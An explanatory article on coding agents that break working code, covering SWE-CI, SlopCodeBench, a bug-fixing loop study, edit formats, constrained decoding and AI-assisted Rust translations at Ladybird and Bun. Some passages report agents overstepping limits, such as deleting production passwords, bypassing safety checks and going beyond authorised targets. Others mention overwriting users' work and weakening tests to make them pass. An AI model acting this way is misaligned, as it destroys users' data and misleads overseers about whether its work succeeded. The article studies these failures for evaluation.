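A coding agent that works on a project for months may make hundreds of edits, and a fault from an early one can stay in the code while later edits build on it. Most of the experiments so far judged a single edit. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents up to 20 rounds of work on the same project. Most of the 20 models tested broke working code in more than three-quarters of their tasks.

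### Comparing test results before and after an edit

A benchmark can detect damage outside the target region by running the same project tests before and after an edit. Any test that passes before the edit but fails after it exposes a regression.

Suppose a programmer asks a model to add the `last` option to `due_dates`, and the project has four tests:

| Test | Before | After | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
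| `due_dates(10, 4)` returns four dates | pass | pass | still works |
| `due_dates(10, 4, gap=14, skip={24})` returns 10, 38 and 52 | pass | fail | regression |
| `last=30` removes later dates | fail | pass | requested change made |
| A negative `count` raises an error | fail | fail | old fault, still there |

The tests must be identical in both runs. An agent that can edit them could make a failing test pass by weakening it, so SWE-CI forbids agents from changing the test folder. Testing the original code more than once also helps, because some tests occasionally fail for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a slow network.

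This method can't detect damage to behaviour that no test covers. If the same edit also changed the default of `gap` from 7 to 30, the first two tests would give the same results as before, and the comparison would still report only one regression. A programmer who fixed that regression might think the edit was safe, although `billing.py` would print a different date. The number of regressions a benchmark finds is therefore a minimum, and it may be far too low if the tests cover as little behaviour as those in many code benchmarks.

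### Twenty rounds on one project

Each SWE-CI task starts from an old version of a real Python project and uses a later version as its target. There are 100 tasks from 68 projects, and on average the two versions are 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agents work towards the later version's tests rather than replaying those commits one by one, so they can take a different route from the developers.

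In each round, an agent called the Architect reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements in ordinary language. A second agent, the Programmer, edits the code to meet them. Both normally use the same model. Separate software then runs the tests and gives the Architect the new results.

Chen and colleagues define the zero-regression rate as the share of tasks in which no edit makes a previously passing test fail. Most models scored below 0.25, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, scored above 0.5. The paper shows the rates in a bar chart, without exact figures. These results are from spring 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

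Most of these models caused regressions in most runs, but the test was strict. A single failure counts even if the agent repairs it in the next round. Skylenage's dataset page, *SWE-CI*, points out that a regression need not be lasting. The agents were also forbidden to run tests, so they couldn't catch a mistake before the round ended. Programmers usually let coding agents run tests, which should prevent some of these regressions.

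The benchmark's main score hides regressions, because it counts only the total number of passing tests. If *n*₀ tests pass at the start, *n* pass now and *n*\* pass in the target version, the agent's progress is

(*n* − *n*₀) / (*n*\* − *n*₀)

Suppose 100 tests pass at the start and 150 pass in the target. An agent that makes 12 more tests pass but breaks 2 ends with 110 passing tests and a progress score of 10/50, or 0.2. An agent that makes 10 more pass and breaks none gets the same score. If the total falls below the starting number, the formula divides by the starting number instead, and the score is negative. The final score is an average over all rounds, which can give later rounds more weight. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, but this alone doesn't show that they broke fewer tests.

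### Agents that extend their own code

People wrote the starting code in SWE-CI, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, first published in March 2026) had agents write a program from scratch and then extend it several times. The benchmark has 36 problems with 3 to 8 steps each, 196 in total.

In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches source code. In the first step, the program searches Python files for exact text or regular expressions. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. The instructions specify only the program's observable behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code. If it writes Python-specific logic throughout the program in the first step, it has to rewrite much of that logic in the second.

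At each step the agent sees the new instructions and its existing code, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. A step counts as fully solved only if the program passes the tests for the new features and all tests from earlier steps. The table shows the share of steps that passed under three standards. The core tests cover only what the instructions mention or show explicitly.

| Model | All tests, old and new | New tests only | Core tests only |
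|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% |

None of the 15 models solved every step of any problem. In nearly half of the steps where GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests, the program failed at least one old test. For Claude Opus 4.7, this happened in about 60% of such steps. Some of these failures are not regressions, because the benchmark carries forward every earlier test, including tests the program never passed. An unrepaired fault from the second step therefore counts against every later step. The published rates combine these old faults with new regressions, which could be separated by comparing test results before and after each step.

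The share of steps that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the first step to 35.5% at the last. Later steps may be harder, so this doesn't prove that the agents' earlier code caused the drop.

In June 2026, GPT-5.5 still led Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, with 14.3%, one step fewer than in the paper. Claude Opus led SWE-CI by a wide margin but ranked behind several OpenAI models on SlopCodeBench. The two benchmarks tested different sets of models, and SWE-CI ran all of its models in the same coding tool, while SlopCodeBench mostly used each company's own tool. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its rank on the other.

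### Does untidy code cause regressions?

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. One measure, which they call erosion, is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. They give each function a weight:

complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, if a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, that function weighs 20 × √100 = 200. If its only other functions are ten with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each, they weigh 3 × √16 = 12 each, or 120 together. The program's erosion is then 200/320, or about 0.63.

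Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and the share of duplicated or needlessly wordy code rose in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's `main` function over eight steps. The function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, `main` handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where one shared helper function would have been enough.

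Code written by people was tidier than the agents' code and deteriorated more slowly. Average erosion across 473 open-source Python projects was 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' code, and erosion rose in only 53% of the projects whose history could be compared. The comparison between people and agents is rough because one step in the benchmark can add a major feature, while a commit in a mature project may change a few lines.

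The benchmark offers almost no evidence that tangled code leads to more failures at the next step. The correlation between erosion and the next step's pass rate was −0.018. Program length was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.212, and the next step also tended to cost more when the program was longer (a correlation of 0.502).

Asking for tidier code didn't improve the results either. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps it fully solved fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Tidier code may still help reviewers, but these tests don't measure that.

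### Repairing programs that already work

Some automated tools ask a model to look for bugs, apply its fix and ask again until it finds nothing more. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, September 2026) tested this process with two small, older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, on 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Only some of the programs passed all of the contest's tests.

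In each round the model received only the current program, with no test results, record of its earlier edits or description of the problem the program was meant to solve. The prompt said that the program might or might not contain bugs. In one version of the experiment the model fixed the most important bug with a small edit, and in the other it returned the whole corrected program.

The table shows the chance per round that a working program broke, in runs that began with a correct program, and that a faulty program started working, in runs that began with a faulty one. In these runs the models always chose the most probable next token, so the same program always got the same response.

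| Model and type of edit | Working program damaged | Faulty program repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, small edits | 29.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini, whole program | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen, small edits | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen, whole program | 9.9% | 1.9% |

Both models damaged working programs more often than they repaired faulty ones, except when Gemini started from faulty programs and rewrote them whole. In that case, it repaired 10.1% of the faulty programs per round and damaged 7.3% of those that had started working. Small edits did more harm overall than whole rewrites, but the prompt for small edits also differed in other ways, so the form of the edit may not be the cause.

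If the repair rate α and the damage rate β stayed constant, the share of working programs would settle at α/(α + β), whatever it was at the start. In the runs that began with correct programs, Gemini's small edits had an α of 0.062 and a β of 0.293, which gives 17%. The real runs don't follow this formula exactly, because once the model labels a program bug-free, it gives the same answer every time and the program stops changing.

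Other programs never settled. In one, Gemini kept changing how the program calculated the length of part of an address:

```diff
# Round 1
-q *= l - k + 1;
+q *= l - k;
# Round 2
-q *= l - k;
+q *= l - k + 1;
```

The second edit restored the original program, so the third repeated the first, and the cycle continued indefinitely. Each time, the model's output described the existing calculation as wrong. In the first round, its explanation included reasons for using `l - k + 1`, the expression it was about to remove. Some cycles alternated between a working and a faulty program, so whether the final program worked depended on when the loop stopped.

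Ordinary software can detect these cycles by storing every version and stopping when one reappears. Running tests after each round and keeping the last version that passed would prevent most of the damage, as long as the tests covered the behaviour in question.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity associated with its judgement that a program had a bug. When they weakened this pattern, the model stopped editing, so it left every correct program intact but repaired none of the faulty ones. Making a model less willing to edit is therefore not enough, and the model also has to distinguish real bugs from imagined ones.

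The experiment shows that a request to find bugs can lead a model to invent them. It doesn't show how often current agents damage working code, since they are much stronger and can usually run tests.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each edit has a 5% chance of causing a regression that nobody notices. If the edits are independent, the chance that 20 edits cause none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 1% per edit, it is about 82%. The 5% is an assumption, because unnoticed regressions are hard to count.

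The same calculation shows that SWE-CI's zero-regression rate depends partly on how many rounds a model takes to finish. A model with a 3.4% risk of regression per round has about a 50% chance of completing 20 rounds without one. A model that finishes in five rounds has about the same chance with a 13% risk per round. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models usually finished early, while weaker ones often used all 20 rounds.

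Real edits are unlikely to be independent. Regressions may be concentrated in certain projects, such as those with many undocumented rules. If half of a team's projects have no risk and the other half have a 10% risk per edit, the average is still 5%. But the share of projects with no regressions after 20 edits is (1 + 0.9²⁰)/2, or 56% instead of 36%, because the same number of regressions, on average, is confined to half of the projects.

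Earlier edits may also make later ones riskier, for instance by leaving two copies of a rule that must change together. If the risk of a regression starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point with each edit, the chance of making 20 edits without one falls to 13%. But a programmer who notices one regression may add a test that prevents the next, and a later edit may repair earlier damage by chance.

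The bug-fixing loop gives some evidence of concentration, since Gemini and Qwen left some programs alone permanently and kept changing others. The evidence that risk rises over time is weaker. In SWE-CI, regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but 20 coin tosses produce at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. Later rounds also include only the tasks a model hasn't yet finished, which are probably harder. For 11 of the models, each regression affected a smaller share of the tests in later rounds.

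### Tracing a regression to one edit

If a test fails after 20 edits, a programmer can use Git's `bisect` command to find the responsible edit in at most five tests. The command tests a version halfway through the history, then one halfway through whichever half must contain the fault, and so on. This works only if the program can run at each version tested, which is one reason the Linux kernel's developers require the kernel to build and run after every patch in a series.

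Agents often put all their work into one large patch, so `bisect` has no smaller commits to search. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits such a patch into single-purpose commits and checks that the tests can still load after each one. On 131 patches by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent, every commit the tool produced passed this check. With four other splitting methods, 21% to 37% of the resulting commit histories contained at least one commit that failed.

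The researchers then asked two smaller models to repair 453 patches that six agents had written for SWE-CI tasks. Every patch had broken tests that used to pass, and a repair counted only if it fixed the failing tests without breaking any others.

| Repairing model | Without the split history | With the split history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 30.8% | 36.0% |

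Providing the split history, along with the commit that `bisect` had identified as the likely cause, helped both models, but about two-thirds of the regressions remained even though tests had already exposed them. In one attempt, a misleading commit message led an agent to repeatedly reconsider a correct repair. Stronger models would probably do better, but rejecting an edit as soon as it breaks a test avoids the need for a repair.

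This doesn't help with a regression that no test detects at the time. But if a customer reports the wrong payment date months later, the programmer can write a test for the correct date and run it on the old versions with `bisect`. If the agent made its edits in small commits, the search may end at a commit that changed little besides the default value of `gap`.

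## Restricting an edit: stated limits, edit formats and type constraints

Tests and Git's `bisect` command find a fault after the edit that caused it. A programmer can also restrict what a model may change before the edit begins. The weakest restriction is an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow. Stronger restrictions prevent the model from changing part of the code.

One small request shows how the methods differ. Suppose a company takes no payments on thousands of days and passes them all to `due_dates` as a list. The function becomes slow, because `d not in skip` searches the list from the start for every date. A programmer asks a model to speed it up without changing the signature. A good answer converts the list to a set, in which Python can look up a value directly:

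```diff
@@ -4,2 +4,3 @@
     days = [start + gap * i for i in range(count)]
-    return [d for d in days if d not in skip]
+    skipped = set(skip)
+    return [d for d in days if d not in skipped]
```

### Stating the limit in the request

The programmer can add "Keep the signature of `due_dates` as it is" to the prompt. This needs no special software, and similar wording made repairs smaller in the experiment with 400 Python functions. But the model can still change any line. In the Java experiments, models often changed signatures despite instructions to keep them.

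Keeping a signature also doesn't determine which callers a change should affect. A small test in August 2026 asked coding agents to add an "expedite" priority to code in which a returns queue and a warehouse queue shared a function for standardising priority labels. The change belonged in the returns code when the written request limited the new priority to returns, and in the shared function when the request approved it for the whole platform.

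When the ticket stated the boundary, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini put the change in the right place in all 12 runs. A third version of the ticket did not state the boundary, and the prompt told agents to ask if the ambiguity mattered. In five of nine runs, the agent asked and stopped. In the other four, it changed code without asking, twice in the returns code and twice in the shared function. All four changes passed every test.

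The tests couldn't show which of the four were right, because they covered only the existing priorities and nobody had decided whether the warehouse should accept the new one. All three runs with Claude Sonnet 5 ended in a question, compared with two of the six other runs. But three runs on one invented task are too few to rank models, and the setups differed in more than the model. Asking also stops the work until someone answers.

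Stated limits had a less consistent effect on unrequested actions in a larger experiment. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) gave Claude Code two versions of each of 76 ordinary tasks, differing only in whether they included a paragraph on what the agent was allowed to do. One task was to tidy a directory that contained temporary files and the only copy of some production passwords. Deleting the passwords counted as overeager. The table shows how often the agent took at least one overeager action.

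| Model in Claude Code | Limits stated | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues regard the stated limits as a flaw in a benchmark because an agent that reads them no longer has to work out what is off limits, though the same effect would be useful to a programmer.

The effect was much weaker in their main benchmark of 500 scenarios, where an explicit limit lowered the rate by only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 and 3.1 for MiniMax-M2.7. Both drops could be due to chance. The researchers had picked the 76 tasks by hand and treat the result from those tasks as an upper bound. The main benchmark also compared different scenarios with and without a limit, instead of running each scenario both ways, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

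The coding tool made a bigger difference than the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of the 500 scenarios in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other three tools. The true rates are probably lower, because human reviewers agreed with only 19 of the 25 flagged runs they sampled. The scenarios concerned actions such as bypassing safety checks, exposing personal data and deleting files, so the study doesn't measure how often agents ignore a limit on changing a signature.

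### Tests that require a name nobody gave

Benchmarks can have the opposite problem, where the task doesn't specify the interface but the tests accept only one. Suppose the task is to add a way to leave out payments after a given day, and a hidden test calls `due_dates(10, 4, last=30)`. A model that names the new parameter `until` has followed the instructions, but its code fails the test with an unexpected keyword argument error.

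SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python issues, has many tests of this kind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that the task didn't specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

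One issue was that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, ignored type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developer who fixed the issue had written but the issue doesn't mention. If a model solves the problem without creating a function with that name, the test file fails at the import.

The audit covered problems that o3 often failed, so its percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the 500, and the 362 unaudited problems may include more.

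A model can pass such tests by remembering the original code. In a Django task, the tests needed an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release history. OpenAI considered 31 of the solved tasks almost impossible. A high score can therefore partly reflect memory, and some failures may be correct code that uses different names.

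OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, partly because of overly strict tests.

Benchmark authors could avoid this problem by putting the required signature in the task. In everyday requests, too, if other code will call a new function by a particular name, the programmer has to give the model that name.

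### How much code each edit format makes a model retype

An edit format is the form in which a model must express a change. The table shows four of them applied to the `due_dates` request.

| Format | What the model writes | What stays out of reach | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | Every line, including the signature | Nothing | Omitted or altered code |
| Search-and-replace | The old `return` line, then the two new lines | Text outside the match | The search text matches nothing, or matches twice |
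| Diff | Line numbers, nearby lines, removed lines and added lines | Lines outside the diff | Wrong line numbers or context, so the diff doesn't apply |
| Infilling a marked region | The two new lines | Everything outside the region | The region is in the wrong place |

When a model rewrites a whole file, it may put a comment such as `# the rest stays the same` in place of unchanged code. If the software saves the answer as written, the file loses that code.

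A model can also miscopy a line, as happened at sketch.dev. Suppose `schedule.py` has grown to 4,000 tokens and the model copies 99,999 of every 100,000 tokens correctly, the same hypothetical rate as for moved code. A whole-file rewrite then has about a 4% chance of at least one copying error. With search-and-replace, the model copies only about 30 tokens for this request, so the chance falls to about 0.03%.

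Errors in search text are also easier to notice. If the model miscopies the old `return` line, the text matches nothing and the tool rejects the edit, whereas a copying error in a whole-file rewrite becomes part of the program. Some tools accept near matches, such as text with different spacing, which allows more edits to succeed but may put some in the wrong place.

None of the first three formats protects the signature from a deliberate change, because a model can edit the `def` line as easily as the `return` line. Infilling protects the signature only if the region to be filled excludes the `def` line and the model can't choose the region.

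The model also has to be able to use the format. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from April 2025, gives scores on a set of programming exercises from Aider, an open-source coding tool. GPT-4o solved 30.7% of them by rewriting whole files but 18.2% with search-and-replace. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had trained on such formats, solved 51.6% with whole files and 52.9% with search-and-replace. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that a safer format can reduce a model's success rate until the model has been trained enough to use it.

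### An experiment with four formats

*How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) compared four edit formats. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, using the text on both sides. This suits infilling, because software can hold the existing code fixed while the model fills several gaps together.

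The researchers trained versions of one such model, DiffuCoder, for each format and tested them on CanItEdit's 105 Python problems, each with a detailed and a brief instruction, for a total of 210 tasks. In "locate, then infill", the model lists the lines to replace and then fills the gaps. In token-by-token editing, it decides whether to keep, replace or delete each token and where to insert new ones.

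| Format | Tasks solved | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|
| Search-and-replace | 23.3% | 5.7% |
| Locate, then infill | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| Whole file | 11.4% | 23.8% |
| Token by token | 5.2% | 50.0% |

Training differed between the formats, so these scores don't prove that search-and-replace is the best one. Its low rate of syntax errors makes sense, however, since most of the file stays unchanged. Its main weakness was matching the search text to the file, and the software could apply only 75% of the answers in this format.

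A second experiment gives better evidence about retyping, because it used the same infilling model throughout and changed only the regions. For the 142 tasks that require edits in several places, the researchers gave the model the correct regions, then altered them in different ways.

| Regions given to the model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Exactly the lines that need changing | 25.4% |
| One region missing | 6.3% |
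| Every region one line wider at each end | 7.7% |
| One unnecessary region added | 20.4% |
| Two unnecessary regions added | 8.5% |

Omitting a region that needs editing is harmful because the model can't make a necessary change. More surprisingly, the model solved less than a third as many tasks when the regions were wider and it had to write a few extra correct lines, even though the regions covered everything that had to change and it could read the original lines. Some of the drop may come from training, because the model was trained on exact regions.

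When the model had to choose the lines itself, it usually chose too few. Its plans contained 1.55 edits on average, compared with 2.78 in the reference solutions. In another test, the infilling model used regions chosen by the search-and-replace model. It solved 10.6% of the tasks that required several edits, slightly fewer than the 11.3% that the search-and-replace model solved alone.

For the `due_dates` request, the programmer knows which lines may change and can mark them. Renaming a parameter throughout a project is harder, because someone must first find every caller, and any caller outside the marked regions stays broken. The exact rates may not carry over to current coding agents, which are much stronger than DiffuCoder and mostly write from left to right.

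### OpenAI's figures on unrequested changes

Edit formats reduce accidental changes, but a model can still do more than the request requires. OpenAI has published several figures on this, each from a different kind of test.

The closest available measure of over-editing is from the GPT-4.1 announcement in April 2025. In OpenAI's internal tests, the rate of extraneous edits to code fell from 9% with GPT-4o to 2% with GPT-4.1. The company didn't explain how it defined an extraneous edit.

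OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) covers a different problem, in which an agent had to undo its own changes in a project that also contained the user's unfinished work. If the agent restored the last saved version of `schedule.py`, for example, it might wipe out a fix the user had just made in the same file.

| Model | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|
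| GPT-5.2-Codex | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of the cases OpenAI chose. These were difficult cases with long runs, so the failure rate in everyday use is probably lower.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without the cautionary prompts it had added for earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites. In separate coding tests, GPT-5.6 also went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI described the rates as low.

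When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a much larger difference. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The 48% is consistent with the low rates from July because a model is more likely to overstep when it can't finish the task within its limits. None of these tests measured changes to function signatures.

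### Locking files and inserting a new body

Software can enforce a limit whatever the model writes. The simplest way is to make some files read-only. Locking `billing.py`, `reminders.py` and the tests keeps the model from altering them, but the signature of `due_dates` is in the same file as the body it has to change. The programmer can separate the two by moving the calculation to a new file:

```python
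# schedule.py, read-only
from dates import find_dates

def due_dates(start: int, count: int, gap: int = 7, *, skip=()) -> list[int]:
    """Days on which payments fall due, leaving out any day in skip."""
    return find_dates(start, count, gap, skip)
```

The model may now edit only `dates.py`, so it can't change the line that defines the parameter names, order and defaults that callers use. If it adds a required parameter to `find_dates`, every call to `due_dates` fails, so even a simple test would catch the mistake.

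File permissions alone may not protect the other files if the agent can run commands. On Linux, a user with write access to a directory can normally delete a read-only file in it and create another with the same name. It is safer to let the agent work on a copy of the project and then take only `dates.py` from that copy.

Software can also prevent the model from changing part of a file. It parses `schedule.py`, finds `due_dates`, asks the model for only the indented lines under the `def` line, and inserts them into the original file. This is infilling in which the software chooses the region to fill. The signature and everything else outside the body stay the same because the model doesn't regenerate them.

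The model should still see the old function body. When given the correct regions to edit, Tao and colleagues' infilling model solved 25.4% of the tasks that required several edits if it could see the code it was replacing, but 14.1% if it couldn't.

The software also has to check that the new text stays inside the function. In Python, an unindented line normally ends a function, so a model's answer could finish the body and then define a second `due_dates` with different parameters, which Python would use instead of the first. The software can catch this by parsing the finished file and comparing its signatures with the original ones.

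A locked signature can also block a good edit or encourage a bad one. A faster body may need a new import at the top of the file, although Python allows imports inside functions. If the request needs another parameter, the model might instead read the value from a global variable, which keeps the signature the same but makes the function depend on something its callers can't see.

### Restricting the next token

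Constrained decoding applies a rule while the model writes. Before the model chooses each token, the software removes any tokens that would break the rule and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

The rule can be a programming language's grammar. Suppose the model has written `return [d for d in days if d not in skipped` and gives probabilities of 90% to `]`, 6% to `and`, and 4% to `)` as the next token. A `)` would be a syntax error here, so the software removes it, and the probability of `]` rises to 0.90/0.96, or about 94%.

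The same method can keep a signature unchanged. If the rule specifies the whole `def` line, only one token is possible at each step, so the model can't write `interval` in place of `gap`.

A grammar guarantees that the code will parse if the model finishes before reaching its token limit, but the code can still call a function that doesn't exist. Type-constrained decoding is stricter because it also tracks which names are available and what type each expression has.

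`due_dates` must return a list of integers. Suppose the model has written `return count`, where `count` is an integer. The software can't reject this yet, because `return count * [0]` would produce a list of integers. The software can only prevent the model from ending the line there. A model that was about to end the line might then continue with `* [0]`, and the function would return a list of zeros, which has the right type but gets every date wrong.

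Type constraints work best when the code has complete type annotations. In `due_dates`, `skip` has no annotation, so the software can't determine how the body may use it. Type constraints also require control over how the model chooses tokens, which programmers can have with an open-weight model. Companies that sell access to closed models usually allow only simpler constraints, such as a fixed data format.

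It is often easier to run a type checker on the finished edit and reject the edit if it has errors. For signatures, a project can require an API comparison before a merge. Both methods check the edit only after the model has written it, so the model may need another attempt.

### Different behaviour under the same signature

The next table shows four new bodies for `due_dates`, all with the original `def` line. It also shows what a type checker would report if the programmer ran one on `schedule.py`.

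| New body | Type checker | `billing.py` | `reminders.py` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | passes | 4 payments, the last on day 31 | days 10, 38, 52 |
| Convert `skip` to a set | passes | as before | as before |
| Yield the dates one at a time | error | error at `len(dates)` | as before |
| Use `range(1, count + 1)` | passes | 4 payments, the last on day 38 | days 38, 52, 66 |
| Use 7 instead of `gap` | passes | as before | days 10, 17, 31 |

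The third row shows the generator problem again. Locking the signature would not prevent it, because the `def` line still declares a list as the return type, but a type checker would catch it.

Neither method catches the last two faults. In the final row, callers can still pass `gap`, but it no longer has any effect. A test that uses the default value would pass, but running the old and new versions with `gap=14` would show the difference.

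Even converting `skip` to a set could break an unusual call. A caller might pass `skip=range(100, 10**9)` to leave out every date from day 100 onwards. The original function checks each date against the range's limits, which takes almost no time. The new one first builds a set of nearly a billion numbers and would probably run out of memory. The signature allows this call, and a test with a short list of skipped days wouldn't reveal the problem.

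## Whole programs translated by AI: Ladybird's JavaScript engine and Bun

Locking a signature or a file works only if most of the code is supposed to stay. Translating a program into another language replaces every line, so the diff shows one whole program removed and another added. Users still expect the program to work as before.

In 2026, two open-source projects used language models to translate existing code to Rust. In February, the developers of the Ladybird web browser translated part of its JavaScript engine from C++ and required the new code to produce exactly the same internal output as the old. In May, the developers of Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, translated more than half a million lines from Zig and relied mainly on their existing tests to check the translation. Ladybird's developers reported no regressions, while Bun's creator had counted 19 by July.

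Both projects chose Rust because its compiler rejects many memory errors that C++ and Zig allow, such as using memory after the program has freed it.

### Ladybird's byte-for-byte rule

Ladybird's JavaScript engine, LibJS, runs the programs in web pages. It turns each program's text into a syntax tree and then into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that an interpreter carries out. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes translating the front end, which is everything up to the bytecode.

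Andreas Kling, Ladybird's founder, used Claude Code and Codex to translate the browser's JavaScript engine into Rust. He decided what to translate, in what order, and how the Rust code should look, and he steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. He then asked different models to look for mistakes. The work produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in about two weeks, and Kling thinks it would have taken him several months by hand.

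Kling required the C++ and Rust front ends to produce byte-for-byte identical output. To check this, software gives both the same script and compares the syntax trees and bytecode they produce.

The translation did not change the interpreter, so identical bytecode should run identically, and nobody has to work out the right result for each script. The comparison also helps locate mistakes, because if the syntax trees match but the bytecode differs, the fault is in the step that turns the trees into bytecode.

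Kling compared the C++ and Rust versions on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, and 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Test262 checks whether an engine follows the JavaScript standard, so it works on engines written in any language. Neither set of tests showed a regression, which means that the Rust version did no worse than the C++ one, though both may have failed some tests.

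People write tests to exercise particular features, but websites contain all sorts of code that no test author thought of. Kling therefore also browsed the web in what he calls lockstep mode, in which the browser does this:

```text
for each script on the page:
    translate it with the C++ front end
    translate it with the Rust front end
    report any difference between the trees or the bytecode
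```

Lockstep mode is differential testing with real websites as inputs, whereas the experiments on refactored Python functions used generated inputs. It suits a front end, which only reads text and returns bytecode, so running it twice does no harm. Running two versions of a payment system this way could charge customers twice.

In February, Ladybird (2026) made the Rust version the default but kept one setting that switched back to C++ and another that ran both versions and compared them. Anyone working on the browser could use the second setting to repeat Kling's check on other websites.

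### The cost of identical bytecode

The rule also rejects differences that don't matter. Bytecode stores intermediate values in numbered slots called registers, and there is usually more than one good way to assign them. Here are two made-up versions of the bytecode for `price + tax * 2`:

```text
Old front end          Another correct version
r1 = price             r2 = price
r2 = tax               r1 = tax
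r2 = r2 * 2            r1 = r1 * 2
r1 = r1 + r2           r2 = r2 + r1
```

Both calculate the same total, but a byte-for-byte comparison fails at the first instruction. A comparison tool could renumber the registers first, but each such exception needs more code, and a mistake in that code could hide a real difference.

Kling instead had the Rust code assign registers the same way the C++ code did. He admits the result has a strong "translated from C++" feel and isn't how a Rust programmer would normally write it. He put compatibility first and planned to simplify the code once the team could retire the old version.

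In March, Ladybird deleted about 20,000 lines of C++ and began removing code that existed only for compatibility. The team could then improve the design, for example by changing how the parser stores syntax trees to save memory. But it could no longer compare each change with the C++ version, so it relies on tests to check later changes. Since February, the project has run JavaScript conformance tests on every pull request.

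The team also replaced its regular-expression engine in March. The old engine produced bytecode directly from the text of a pattern, while the new one first builds a syntax tree so that it can optimise the pattern. Requiring the same bytecode would have ruled out those optimisations, so the developers imported the regular-expression tests from V8 and WebKit, the projects behind Chrome's and Safari's engines. The new engine ran one benchmark about six times faster.

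A JavaScript front end is one of the easiest parts of a browser to compare with its translation. A commenter at LWN (2026) expected the method to be much harder to use for most of Ladybird's code, and thought the greater danger would come later, when experienced Rust programmers redesign the translated parts.

### How Bun's developers organised the translation

Bun includes a package manager, a test runner and a bundler, which combines a project's files for release. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner (2026), gives the most detailed account of the translation. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and its Claude Code runs on Bun. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model for much of the translation, so most of the figures below come from the company that sells the model.

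JavaScript frees unused memory automatically, but Zig programmers have to free it themselves. Mixing the two had caused many crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Sumner wanted Rust's protection with as few other changes as possible, so he aimed for code that looked like a line-by-line conversion of the 535,496 lines of Zig. About a fifth of Bun's code was in C++, and Bun still embeds several C and C++ libraries.

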